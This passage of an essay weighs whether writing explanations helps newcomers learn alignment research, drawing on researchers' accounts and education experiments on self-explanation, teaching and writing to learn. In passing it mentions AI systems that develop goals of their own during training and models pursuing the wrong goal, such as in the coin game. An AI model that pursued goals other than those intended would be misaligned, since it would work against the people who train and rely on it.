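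This is better evidence than a general statement that writing helped, because Shah estimated what he would have done without an audience. It suggests that the work was worth a lot to him as a newcomer and less once he knew the field. But the hours include both reading and summarising, and he may have mainly wanted to read. The summaries did help him remember. He searched his database of them a couple of times a week, often to find out what he had thought of a paper. However, he lists the newsletter's benefits as helping researchers learn about areas outside their own, helping newcomers learn without a mentor, and improving the reputations of the field, his research centre and himself, and doesn't mention his own understanding.

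Shah's views did settle down. Two years later he recalled that in 2018 they had changed wildly every couple of months, whereas he still broadly agreed with what he had said in August 2019. He had written an enormous number of summaries in between, but he had also worked in the field and talked to other researchers, so it is unclear how much the summaries contributed. The same uncertainty applies to a beginner who followed the usual advice and distilled the first post of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known series about AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. The beginner found every sentence heavy on first reading but the series much easier months later. Distilling the post may have helped, but texts also get easier for anyone who spends months in a field.

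### Three days on an afternoon's mathematics

A less positive account concerns one of Wentworth's own posts, which a volunteer distilled in May 2022. The post is about an agent that is unsure which of many possible worlds it is in, and that never chooses an option when another would be better in all of them. The result is that such an agent can be modelled as using conditional probability, weighing the possible worlds in light of what it has observed.

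The distillation explains this with somebody choosing a restaurant from online reviews. Imagine writing a list in advance that gives a choice of restaurant for every set of reviews you might see. When you fill in the line for one particular set, you can ignore every world in which different reviews would have appeared, because you would be using another line. So for that line you pick the restaurant *A* that maximises

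Σ *P*(*X*) *u*(*A*, *X*)

where the sum covers only the worlds *X* in which those reviews would appear, *P*(*X*) is the weight you give to each world, and *u*(*A*, *X*) is how much you would like the food. Dividing the sum by the total weight of those worlds turns it into your expected enjoyment given the reviews. The total is the same whichever restaurant you choose, so the division doesn't change which one is best.

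The distiller took 2 to 3 hours to understand the mathematics and about three days to produce the whole piece. At eight hours a day, understanding took roughly a tenth of the time. Wentworth also spent about 2 hours discussing drafts, although the call for distillers was meant to save researchers time. The distiller was not satisfied with the result and thought that the point now seemed fairly obvious and that the explanation used far too many words.

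The distiller already understood the mathematics here before explaining it, so writing the explanation exposed few gaps in their understanding. A possible exception came at the end, when the distiller wondered whether Wentworth thought the interpretation was deep, and whether that was where they differed. Three days of writing hadn't settled whether the idea was simple or the distiller had missed something.

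Byrnes, by contrast, began with a field he didn't know. Shah was also keenest to read and summarise when he was new. So perhaps people learn most from explaining things they find confusing, and should stop once further work would only make the text nicer for readers. That is a guess based on three people who differed in many other ways. It also fits poorly with the comment attributed to Byrnes, which encourages people to write about something once it no longer confuses them.

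People who write mainly to learn may not need to publish. The reader who found many distillations mediocre had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title, and attributed this to beginners publishing what they wrote while learning. Another alignment writer filled private journals with ideas for a long time before writing in public. Someone who replied to that account tries to write private notes to the same standard as public ones, to get better at communicating.

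### Mistakes that survived the writing

Nobody else can correct notes that stay private. Byrnes reports that in 2025 he rethought and rewrote all of two posts about human social drives after his colleague Seth Herd caught a critical mistake in an early draft. Byrnes hadn't seen the problem while writing the draft, but Herd needed the draft to find it.

An earlier case took longer to sort out. In his review of 2024, Byrnes mentions that he had replaced a flawed instalment of a series on how the brain judges thoughts to be good or bad. Although he is an experienced and prolific explainer, the replacement also needed an important correction, which he lists in his 2025 review.

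The same episode also supports the case for writing. In late 2023 Byrnes had guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired, but confusion about how social status works was holding him back. In early 2024 he cleared up that confusion and wrote two posts on status, as well as the replacement instalment. He then understood the drive well enough to ask how the brain might produce it, and by the end of the year he had a rough theory. This is close to the real example that Hallgren's essay lacked, of somebody getting further on a research problem after clarifying an idea. However, the posts were mostly his own ideas, and he doesn't say whether he cleared up the confusion by writing them or had already done so.

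Writing can also leave a researcher aware of a confusion but unable to resolve it. Byrnes planned a piece on futures with several competing AI systems but gave up after ending up with a pile of notes and "much lingering confusion", partly because he had come to expect a single dominant system. In 2025 he found that writing dialogues with himself helped him make progress when he was stuck. Even so, he compares that year's alignment work to wading through waist-deep mud, and his neuroscience research the year before to zipping down a street.

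He wrote a lot in both years, so a lack of writing doesn't explain the difference. His explanation is that neuroscientists have already done huge numbers of relevant experiments, and that a question about how the brain works definitely has an answer. Neither is true of aligning a kind of AI that nobody has built. With so little experimental evidence, the problems that writing exposes are harder to fix.

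Shah gives a more general reason to doubt that a good summary shows full understanding. When a paper left him with a negative impression, he expected that in about 90% of cases, talking to its authors would improve his opinion. He thought his criticisms were often too strong or rested on a misunderstanding, because authors know more about why their approach might be useful than they put in the paper. This was one reason he kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter.

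The 90% is a prediction, not a count, and a higher opinion isn't always a more accurate one, since people can be persuasive about their own work. But if he was roughly right, someone can summarise a paper competently without understanding why it seemed worth doing, and would learn why by talking to the authors for half an hour. Shah's readers rarely corrected him. Apart from one colleague, they commented on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks. He knew of very few mistakes he had made in running it, and thought this was mainly because he got so little feedback.

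### Who gives these accounts

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who kept writing and did well in their field. Suppose 100 newcomers each spend a month writing explanations. Twenty find it clarifying and continue, while 80 find it tedious and stop. If only those 20 publish their reflections, every published account will be favourable, just as it would be if the month had helped all 100.

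Enjoying writing could also make its benefits look larger. Nanda's *Mini Blog Post 27* reviews a month of daily blogging. He had planned to spend 15 minutes a day but was spending 3 hours or more by the end, and he was still really glad he did it. Someone who disliked writing probably wouldn't have let it grow that much, so his satisfaction is weak evidence of how they would feel. He also wrote the review only a week after finishing, too early to know whether the month had affected his research.

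The awkward details deserve more trust than the writers' enthusiasm, because the writers had little to gain from including them. The distiller had just published the piece and could have left out the three days. Byrnes could have thanked Herd without mentioning a critical mistake.

Even an honest writer can easily credit writing for a benefit that came from something else. In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022), Byrnes recalls working on AI safety in his spare time. He made faster progress when his day job was on military navigation algorithms, which had never excited him much, because his mind went to AI safety in the evenings and in the shower. A long writing project may help in a similar way, by keeping one problem on the writer's mind for months, but a good collaborator or a demanding reading group might do the same.

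People can report fairly reliably that they got stuck when they sat down to write, how long a draft took, or who found the mistake in it. They can't observe how much they would have understood if they had spent the same months differently. A writer could estimate this a little better by listing what they think they understand before they start, then recording whether drafting, an exercise or a colleague led to each change of mind. Byrnes kept a related list during 2025 of things he thought he knew that he hadn't known in 2024, and it got pretty long. He kept it to cheer himself up, though, and doesn't say how many items he owed to writing.

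## Controlled experiments on explaining, teaching and writing

Researchers' own accounts lack a comparison, which experiments can supply by randomly assigning some people to write an explanation and others to, say, reread the source. Psychologists and education researchers have run well over a hundred experiments of roughly this kind. Most of the participants were schoolchildren or undergraduates learning things that other people already knew. This makes the results easier to score than those of alignment research, but it also makes them harder to apply to alignment.

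### How to read an effect size

Three extra marks may be a lot on one test and very little on another, so researchers convert each result into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average. *Evidence-based recommendations for teaching writing* (Graham, Collins and Ciullo, 2024) sets out the usual calculation for studies that test pupils before and after. Graham here is Steve Graham, who researches writing instruction at Arizona State University, not the essayist Paul Graham.

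effect size = (writers' average gain − comparison group's average gain) ÷ standard deviation of the final scores

Suppose the writers improve from 50 marks to 65, the comparison group improves from 50 to 62, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (15 − 12) ÷ 10 = 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the median writer does better than about 62% of the comparison group. An effect of 0.5 would raise that to 69%, and 0.8 to 79%. By convention 0.25 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Steve Graham and his co-authors prefer to compare an effect with others from the same area of research.

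The effect size also depends on how much the participants' scores vary. In a group with a standard deviation of 5, the same three marks would be an effect size of 0.6. People who apply to work on alignment are probably more alike than a year group at a school, so an effect size from a school is a poor guide to how many extra marks, or insights, these applicants would gain.

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Most of the meta-analyses below use Hedges' *g*, an effect size with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

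### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the most direct test of the diagnostic claim in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) recounts how they taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood 48 things such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower ratings. The effect size in two of the studies was 0.49.

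In that sequence, the question and the expert's text could also have lowered the ratings. Gaviria and Corredor used neither when they repeated the experiment with 255 students in Colombia. Each student rated their understanding of eight events in Colombian history, wrote a causal explanation of one, and rated that one again. The average rating fell by 0.99 points. This result may be more relevant to alignment than the one for zippers, because a historical explanation, like an argument about alignment, makes claims about causes that nobody can rerun. But every student wrote an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment how far the ratings would have fallen without one.

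The drop is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Somebody who doesn't know a country's capital usually notices straight away, but *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, somebody who knows that developers use reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful might feel that they know how reinforcement learning does this.

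Carelessness with the first rating doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. When Rozenblit and Keil warned participants that a test was coming, the drop was smaller but did not disappear, according to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post that quotes their paper. Education doesn't reliably remove the drop either. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. In Gaviria and Corredor's own experiment, however, ratings fell by about half a point less among students who had taken a course in Colombian history.

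Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, raised a more serious difficulty. They asked people recruited online to rate how well they understood six things, explain one of them in writing, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, other participants typed out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table gives the average fall in ratings on the seven-point scale.

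| Experiment | The thing they explained | The five things they didn't explain | All six things, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | No copying group |
| 2 (devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (devices, nature and economics) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain how a zipper works, people reported knowing less about both zippers and helicopters. In the third experiment, they even lowered their ratings for how snow forms. Copying out a description of a bedroom also lowered the ratings, so part of the drop wasn't caused by explaining. With that part subtracted, people's ratings of the things they had explained fell by 0.17 of a point in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third, while their ratings of things they hadn't explained fell by 0.25 and 0.27.

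Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining one thing lowers confidence in other things more than in the thing explained, since the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers ended up rating their understanding of speedometers higher and of everything else lower. The results are still a problem for the diagnostic claim. A distiller who drafts an explanation of one theorem and comes away less sure about five others hasn't learned which theorem to reread.

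A rating from one to seven may be too crude to settle this, though. Someone who gets stuck halfway through a sentence about how a zipper's teeth lock together knows where they got stuck, even if their overall rating doesn't show it. Nobody asked the participants to list their gaps. Like Peters's students, they worked from memory, and they had no particular reason to care about zippers.

Two other explanations for the lower ratings seem less likely. People might learn from the task how much detail "understanding" should involve, and rate themselves more strictly afterwards. But Meyers and colleagues explained this before the first rating in the later experiments, and the ratings still fell. Less reflective people might also have dropped out when told to write an explanation, since the groups that finished the explaining task were smaller (156 people against 172 in the second experiment, and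 119 against 145 in the third). Meyers and colleagues reply that the imbalance was greater in the third experiment, where the effects were smaller.

The copying result also casts doubt on the size of earlier effects, including the 0.99 in Colombia, although most earlier comparison groups showed no drop. Peters's comparison of writing with thinking alone suggests that writing adds something, though it may not add much.

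A lower rating of one's own understanding could also be too low, and people who admit ignorance don't necessarily reconsider their views. Meyers and colleagues cite three failed attempts to replicate a well-known finding that explaining a policy makes people's political views more moderate. Participants in those replications rated their understanding of the policies lower after explaining them, but mostly kept their opinions. An alignment researcher could likewise discover that they can't explain why a safety plan would work and still believe in it.

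### Explaining things to oneself

The evidence is stronger for the learning claim, which is that explaining also improves understanding. Much of it concerns self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves as they study it. This often teaches people more than reading the material twice, according to Meyers and colleagues, who cite a 1994 experiment by the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues as part of the evidence.

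Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, pooled 69 effect sizes from 64 reports on school pupils and adults. The researchers had prompted some learners to explain things as they studied or solved problems. The average effect size was 0.55, which puts the median self-explainer above about 71% of the comparison group. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the learners usually wrote their explanations down, though a few studies used speech.

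The results varied with what people were studying and what the prompt asked for. Clearing House Unterricht, a group at the Technical University of Munich that summarises education research for teachers, breaks them down in *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023). Prompts helped most with studying a text (0.79), less with solving problems (0.48), and least with studying worked examples (0.36). This is encouraging for distillers, who mostly study texts.

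Prompts to work out the meaning of a concept had an average effect of 0.87, and prompts to justify something had an average effect of 0.42. Prompts about the learner's own understanding averaged 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is some evidence, though from only three studies, against the idea that writing helps mainly by making people look for gaps in their understanding. Perhaps people learn more from trying to say what a concept means, and find the gaps as they do so.

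Explaining something can also teach people more than describing it. Meyers and colleagues discuss work by Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo, who showed people items from different categories. Some participants explained why an item might belong to its category, while others described it carefully. Those who explained were more likely to discover the subtle rule that determined each item's category. This fits the idea that people learn more from knowledge transforming than from knowledge telling.

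That experiment had a rule to find. People trying to explain something look for a pattern that ties the cases together, which could be a mistake when the cases have little in common. Researchers have a handful of examples of AI models pursuing the wrong goal, from simple games and a few larger systems. A writer could easily produce a neat but false explanation of them all.

The benefit may also fade. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests of carrying out procedures, understanding concepts, and adapting a procedure to a new kind of problem. It found much less evidence that the gains lasted or that self-explanation worked in ordinary classrooms. Self-explanation worked better when learners had help producing good explanations, and somebody distilling a paper alone usually has none.

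### Preparing to teach, and teaching

A distillation has readers, so writing one is closer to teaching than to explaining something to oneself. People often say that the best way to learn a subject is to teach it, but teaching involves several activities. *Learning by teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) separates three: preparing to teach, explaining, and interacting with students, for example by answering their questions. Each could help the teacher learn in a different way. Somebody preparing a lesson may read more carefully because they expect to explain the material, and may learn a good deal even if they never teach the lesson.

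Keiichi Kobayashi has pooled the experiments on learning by teaching twice and estimated the effects of preparing to teach and of explaining separately. The earlier meta-analysis, *Learning by Preparing-to-Teach and Teaching*, covered 28 studies. The later one, Kobayashi (2024), covered 39 and examined whether teaching still helps people who didn't know while studying that they would have to teach.

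| What participants did | What the comparison group did | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Studied in order to teach, but didn't teach | Studied without expecting to teach | 0.35 |
| Studied in order to teach, then taught | Studied without expecting to teach | 0.48 |
| Studied without expecting to teach, then taught | Studied without expecting to teach | −0.02 |
| Studied in order to teach, then taught | Studied in order to teach, but didn't teach | 0.38 |

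The first row comes from the earlier meta-analysis and the rest from the later one. In the earlier one, the second row's figure was 0.56. The figures don't add up exactly because they come from different sets of studies, and some are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the last row, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data, runs from 0.17 to 0.60. Still, both preparing and teaching seem to help, and the earlier meta-analysis also found benefits after a delay.

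Surprisingly, people who learned that they had to teach some material only after studying it gained nothing on average from teaching it. The average effect was −0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.11, so any benefit is probably small. Kobayashi concludes that preparing to teach makes the teaching itself more useful.

This compared groups of studies, which may have differed in other ways. Kobayashi found that the gap wasn't due to some studies giving the comparison group a better study method, or to whether participants taught in writing. The finding about writing doesn't show that people learn as much from writing an explanation as from giving one aloud. A speaker can also get questions from a listener, Fiorella's third element, while a writer has to wait until somebody reads the draft.

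If the result applies to distillation, it matters whether people decide to write before or after they read. Karnofsky reads only in order to write, so he is always preparing to explain. Somebody who reads a paper out of curiosity and decides a month later to distil it for a grant application seems more like the participants who gained nothing. Unlike them, a distiller can reread the whole paper with an explanation in mind, and probably should.

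### Writing to learn at school

Education researchers call writing assignments "writing to learn" when they are meant to teach a subject such as biology rather than to improve pupils' writing. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay (2020), in *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics*, pooled 56 studies of such assignments in grades 1 to 12 (ages about 6 to 18). According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), the studies involved 6,235 pupils. In 73% of the studies the comparison group did no such writing, and in the rest it did less. The writing ranged from brief notes to long arguments.

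The average effect was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.41. In a class of 30, an effect of 0.30 would move the middle pupil from about 15th in the science test to 11th or 12th, if only that pupil did the writing assignments. This is a modest but worthwhile gain for an easy change to a lesson.

Both groups had the same teaching time and content, according to The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for writing during math class*, so the students who wrote did not get extra lessons. They may still have spent more of that time going back over the material. Steve Graham and his co-authors list this rehearsal as one of several ways writing could help, along with choosing what matters, organising it, and putting it into one's own words.

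Twenty-five of the studies did not assign pupils or classes to groups at random, and their average effect was 0.42. The 31 true experiments had an average effect of 0.21, which would put the median writer above 58% of the comparison group rather than 62%. The difference could be due to chance, since Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay found no reliable link between a study's quality and its result. But 0.21 is the safer estimate of the effect of writing itself, because in the other studies the writers may have had better teachers or been keener to begin with.

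#### Why writing sometimes seemed to make things worse

Results varied widely across studies. The Hechinger Report describes one in which the writers improved more than twice as much as average, while in 18% of the studies (about ten), pupils who wrote learned less than those who didn't. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay looked for a kind of assignment that reduces learning and didn't find one.

Some of the negative results are probably due to chance. Even if writing always had a true effect of 0.30, a study with 20 pupils in each group would come out negative about 17% of the time, because a few strong pupils could happen to be in the comparison group. With about 55 in each group, the average size here, that falls to roughly 6%, or three studies out of 56, but ten were negative. This calculation is rough, since some studies were much smaller than average and many compared whole classes, which makes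 chance differences larger. Still, it seems likely that some pupils really would have learned more by doing something else.

Someone deciding whether to spend a month on distillations is in the same position as one of these classes. Writing is reasonable to try given the average result, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict whether it will suit a particular person.

#### What kind of writing

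Clearing House Unterricht also lists the average effect for different kinds of assignment. Several of the comparisons bear on distillation.

| Assignment | Average effect size | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.67 | 7 |
| Informational text | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.60 | 18 |
| Journal | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 | 18 |
| Analysing and interpreting | 0.36 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 38 |
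| Recording information | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 | 17 |
| With prompts to think about one's own learning | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.55 | 30 |
| Without such prompts | 0.15 | −0.01 to 0.31 | 25 |

These numbers fit Bereiter and Scardamalia's theory quite well, since pupils seem to have gained about twice as much from analysing material as from recording it. But none of the differences were statistically significant, and with this many categories a few large gaps would turn up by chance. The result for prompts also conflicts with the self-explanation studies, where prompts about one's own understanding did little.

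The type of test may matter more than the type of text. The average effect was 0.38 on tests with open-ended questions and 0.10 on multiple-choice tests, where the confidence interval easily included zero. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant either. Open-ended questions may measure deeper understanding that multiple-choice questions miss, or pupils who had practised writing about the topic may just have got better at writing answers about it. People in alignment largely judge newcomers by their writing, so a mentor reading an applicant's distillations would have the same trouble distinguishing deeper understanding from practice at writing.

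In an experiment by Hand, Hohenshell and Prain (2004), which Clearing House Unterricht uses as its example, pupils did something close to writing distillations. Seventy-three tenth-graders in four biology classes each wrote a 500-word textbook article explaining a biotechnology topic to younger students. Two of the classes then wrote a short newspaper article that developed the same ideas, while the other two copied from the board or did worksheets for the same length of time. The two groups had done equally well on a test after the first article. After the second, the classes that had written it were ahead by 0.70, and eight weeks later they were ahead by 1.09.

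Explaining the same material a second time, for different readers, may have taught pupils a lot, and this is a rare case in which the advantage had grown two months later. But with only two classes on each side, one good teacher or one disruptive pupil could account for much of the difference. Copying from the board is also a weak comparison.

#### Does practice make better writers?

Steve Graham and his co-authors report that when teachers simply had pupils write more, the pupils' writing improved, but too little to be meaningful. This held for both younger children and teenagers, and it is a problem for the training claim. Pupils did improve when somebody taught them strategies for planning and revising, gave them feedback, or had them work on drafts together.

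If extra practice alone barely improves pupils' writing, it is unlikely to do much for a different skill, such as finding new results. Meyers and colleagues note that training in one area, such as chess, seldom improves performance in others. Children learning to write do differ from adults learning to do research, and the pupils in these studies did learn more about the subjects they wrote on. Still, a beginner who writes to become a better researcher should at least find someone to criticise the drafts.

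#### Newer results

A more recent meta-analysis, *Science Writing Interventions and Student Achievement*, pooled ten experiments with 3,255 pupils and found a much larger average effect of 0.726. It was presented as a poster at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026. Ten studies are too few to conclude that science writing is more than twice as effective as people thought in 2020, and the average includes pupils' achievement in writing as well as in science. Explanatory writing did better than argumentative writing in the new analysis, whereas arguments came out slightly ahead in 2020, so the order probably isn't stable.

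Undergraduates are a better match for people who write distillations, but the evidence on them is more scattered. IES's *Meta-analysis of College Writing Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024) describes a project that should combine this evidence. The US Department of Education's research institute is funding it until June 2027, and the researchers expect to include 200 to 300 studies. They plan to report what students learned about their subjects separately from how well they wrote.

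### Learning something when nobody has the answers

In all these experiments on learning, the researchers knew the correct answers. A pupil who writes a fluent but mistaken account of how vaccines work will lose marks, and the researchers will count that against writing. If a newcomer to alignment writes an equally fluent and mistaken account of why a safety method would work on a more capable model, there may be no test to reveal the mistake, and both the writer and the readers may become more confident in the account. Experiments on settled material can't show how often this happens, because the researchers already knew which explanations were wrong.

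The pupils could also trust what they were reading, because biology textbooks are mostly right. A pupil who manages to explain one has usually learned something true. Alignment papers are more likely to contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. A distiller trying hard to make sense of a flawed argument might find the flaw, or might come up with a reason to accept the argument anyway. Higher scores on a biology test don't show which happens more often.

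Parts of alignment do have answers, though, so researchers could run better experiments than these. They could give newcomers a description of the coin game and ask half of them to write an explanation of what the model has learned, while the other half discuss it in pairs for the same length of time. Everybody would then predict what the model will do when somebody moves the coin, and again when somebody makes the wall at the end of the level passable. Langosco and colleagues' results would supply the answers. (The participants would have to be people who hadn't already heard them.)

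A second experiment could test whether writing helps people find mistakes. The organisers would insert an error in a key step of a sound paper, then randomly assign people to distil the paper, work through exercises on it or reread it. If 12 out of 40 distillers found the error, compared with 5 out of 40 in each of the other groups, that would be better evidence for the advice to write distillations than any average from school studies. The experiment would need about 120 volunteers for a day each, which is less time than many of them would spend on a single distillation.

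## Studies of whether teaching and short courses improve doctoral students' research

Studies of graduate students come closer to testing the training claim than the experiments on explaining did. Education researchers asked students to write up their own research and graded the write-ups at points a year or more apart. None of the students wrote distillations, but some taught, took short courses or wrote papers with a supervisor, and each of these activities partly resembles what newcomers to alignment are told to do.

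### How to grade a research proposal

Most of these studies use a version of the scoring guide set out in full in *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills*, by Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues. Raters score a proposal on each of ten skills, from 0 (absent) through 1 (novice) and 2 (intermediate) to 3 (proficient). To do well on hypotheses, for example, a student has to state testable expectations and propose a study that could distinguish them from other plausible explanations. Doing well on conclusions requires explaining what it would mean if the results differed from the prediction. At least two people score each proposal without knowing who wrote it, then settle disagreements by discussion.

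Timmerman and colleagues graded 100 students this way at the start and end of an academic year. Those with little research experience improved at using the literature, explaining why their question mattered, framing hypotheses and planning their analysis. More experienced students improved at analysis and at drawing conclusions. Neither group improved much at considering alternative explanations and limitations, which is discouraging because much of the work in alignment consists of that.

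### Students who taught

*Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (2011), by the education researcher David Feldon, used this guide to compare 49 science and engineering students who both taught and did research with 46 who only did research, at three American universities. Each student submitted a proposal in the autumn, revised it during the year without feedback from the research team, and resubmitted it in late spring.

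The students who taught improved more than the other group at two of the ten skills. They finished 0.27 points ahead on hypotheses and 0.32 points ahead on experimental design, which is roughly a quarter to a third of the step from novice to intermediate. Feldon reports effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.48 in the main text but 0.58 and 0.63 beside the graphs, and doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which effect size is used, the median student who taught did better than 66% to 74% of those who didn't.

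Luck probably isn't the main problem, although with ten skills to compare, it could easily produce one or two differences. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than once in 200 times if teaching had no effect. The result for experimental design meets that threshold, at 0.002, and the result for hypotheses narrowly misses it, at 0.006.

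The main problem is that the students weren't randomly assigned to teach. Feldon adjusted for their earlier research experience, their scores on two tests of scientific reasoning and the quality of their first proposals. But students who start at the same level may still improve at different rates for reasons other than teaching. Suppose attentive supervisors encourage their students to teach and also comment on their proposals, which the study allowed. The students who taught would then improve more even if teaching had no effect. This is plausible because research discussed in *Cumulative Advantage in Research Skills* suggests that students' initial ability and motivation affect the amount and quality of mentoring they get.

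An attentive supervisor should help with more than two skills, though, and Feldon likewise argues that a general improvement in writing would have raised the other scores. This reasoning would be more persuasive if he had predicted which two skills would improve, but he had expected larger gains on all ten.

### What might carry over from explaining to research

Explaining can train someone to do research only if the skills carry over, so it matters which parts of research an explainer practises. Feldon expects teaching to improve research to the extent that both involve the same kind of thinking. He has in mind teaching that helps students with their own investigations. A teacher whose students are each working on a different problem has to think through a new hypothesis and design for each one. A research assistant, by contrast, may work all year on a few similar projects, with a question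 and method that the head of the laboratory chose before the assistant arrived.

In some ways a distiller is more like the research assistant, because someone else has already chosen the question and worked out an answer. The table compares what a distiller practises with what happened to the students who taught.

| Part of research | Does distilling a paper exercise it? | Did the students who taught improve more? |
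|---|---|---|
| Framing a testable hypothesis | Partly, when the distiller has to pin down a vague claim | Yes |
| Designing an experiment | Only if the distiller asks what would separate rival explanations | Yes |
| Basing conclusions on evidence | Yes, if the distiller checks each step | No clear difference |
| Identifying limitations | Yes, if the distiller looks for objections | No clear difference |
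| Choosing a problem | Hardly at all | Not scored separately |

These findings don't support the idea that explaining known results is best at training people to judge evidence. They don't refute it either, because guiding a student's project is different from checking a published argument, and a study of 95 people could miss a small gain.

Choosing a problem is the hardest part of research to practise by distilling. The raters scored how well students explained why their question mattered, but a student can explain that well and still have picked an unproductive question. To learn from a bad choice, someone has to make it and see the results. A distiller who ends with a list of open questions, as Hallgren suggests, gets a little practice at choosing problems, and gets more by trying to answer one.

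Kang, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge tracing*, looked for transfer between research skills directly, using several years of biology doctoral students' writing. They call transfer complete if one skill predicts later performance on a second skill as well as the second skill's own history does, and partial if it predicts it less well. In their model, a number *k* represents how much carries over:

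new estimate = old estimate + (1 − old estimate) × earlier skill × *k*

Suppose the model gives a student a 40% chance of knowing how to use experimental controls, and a score of 70% for drawing conclusions the year before. For that pair of skills, *k* was about 0.35, so the estimate for controls rises by 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.35, or about 15 percentage points, to 55%.

Kang and colleagues tested every pairing of 13 skills, including overall writing quality, to see whether students' earlier scores for one skill improved predictions of their later scores for the other. They found significant improvements for only one later skill, the use of controls and replication, which nine of the other 12 skills helped predict. Those predictions were still poor. For example, adding earlier scores for experimental design raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.014 to 0.084, where 1 would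 be a perfect prediction. The researchers ran a simulation to show that nine significant results for one skill couldn't be a coincidence, but they treated the nine as independent. All nine involved predicting the same scores, so a single fluke in those scores could have produced several of them.

Writing quality was one of the nine skills, but it didn't significantly improve predictions of any of the others, such as framing hypotheses or analysing data. This is some evidence against the hope that better prose will lead to better research. The sample was small for this kind of analysis, though, so the study may have missed some real transfer.

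### Boot camps and summer programmes

Many doctoral programmes in the life sciences offer new students a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or a summer "bridge" programme of four to eight weeks. In *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017) followed 294 students, 48 of whom had attended such a programme, at 53 American institutions. The students submitted a piece of research writing from before they started and another at the end of each of their first two years. Raters scored the writing without knowing who wrote it. The researchers also counted publications and conference papers, and surveyed the students about their confidence, their supervisors and their sense of belonging.

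The researchers made 115 comparisons between students who had attended and students who hadn't. If the programmes had no effect, about six of these would be expected to be statistically significant by chance. Two were significant in one version of the analysis and four in a version with more adjustments, all in favour of the students who had not attended. None remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The groups hardly differed on measures of the skills the programmes had most often covered, which were data analysis, programming, experimental design and academic writing.

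Feldon and colleagues had predicted this. People generally learn more from the same hours of teaching when they are spread out, and the researchers cite a comparison in which students did better in a six-month statistics course than in an eight-week course with the same content. Students tend not to notice the difference and may take a course's intensity as a sign that it is working, which would explain why boot camps get enthusiastic reviews. The timing may also have been wrong, because students seem to make little progress in experimental design until they can use the literature and frame a hypothesis.

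Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied on behalf of an organisation that runs two-day courses in programming and data skills. Word agrees that longer courses are better when available, but objects that the study lumped together programmes with different aims. If a dozen of the 48 students had attended a programme that taught writing well, averaging the results could have hidden their gains. Word also notes that all the students went on to two years of doctoral training, which may have taught everyone the same things. Her evidence that her own courses work comes from surveys in which 77% of respondents felt more confident with the tools they had learned. Feldon and colleagues had warned against relying on such self-reports to measure skills, though they are reasonable evidence of confidence.

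The study is seriously limited by its small number of participants. By a rough calculation, if the programmes had a true effect of 0.3, a comparison of 48 students with 246 others would reach significance only about half the time, even before the correction. For the 21 students who had been taught academic writing, it would do so only about a quarter of the time. The study therefore makes a large, lasting benefit unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one. The students were also not assigned to the programmes at random.

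The null result is a reason to expect a six-week alignment course to have modest effects on research skill, and to give little weight to participants' satisfaction. The course could still help, because weekly meetings spread out the teaching better than a boot camp does, and a newcomer with no supervisor may not learn the same things elsewhere within two years. A one-month writing contest is less like anything in the study. Contestants produce a finished piece of work, which many boot camps may not have required, but they may get no teaching at all, and no comments until the judging is over.

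Short programmes can also change careers without improving skills much. Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, evaluated the CeMENT mentoring workshop in a randomised trial, which makes selection effects much less of a concern. The workshop lasted two days (Princeton University, *Research Briefs*, 2020). Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, found that women who received the mentoring had three more co-authors before tenure, 1.6 more publications and 43 more citations than those who didn't. These women already had doctorates and research jobs, and may have mostly needed contacts and advice. If an alignment contest introduces its winners to established researchers, it could help them similarly, even if the writing taught them nothing.

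### Writing with feedback

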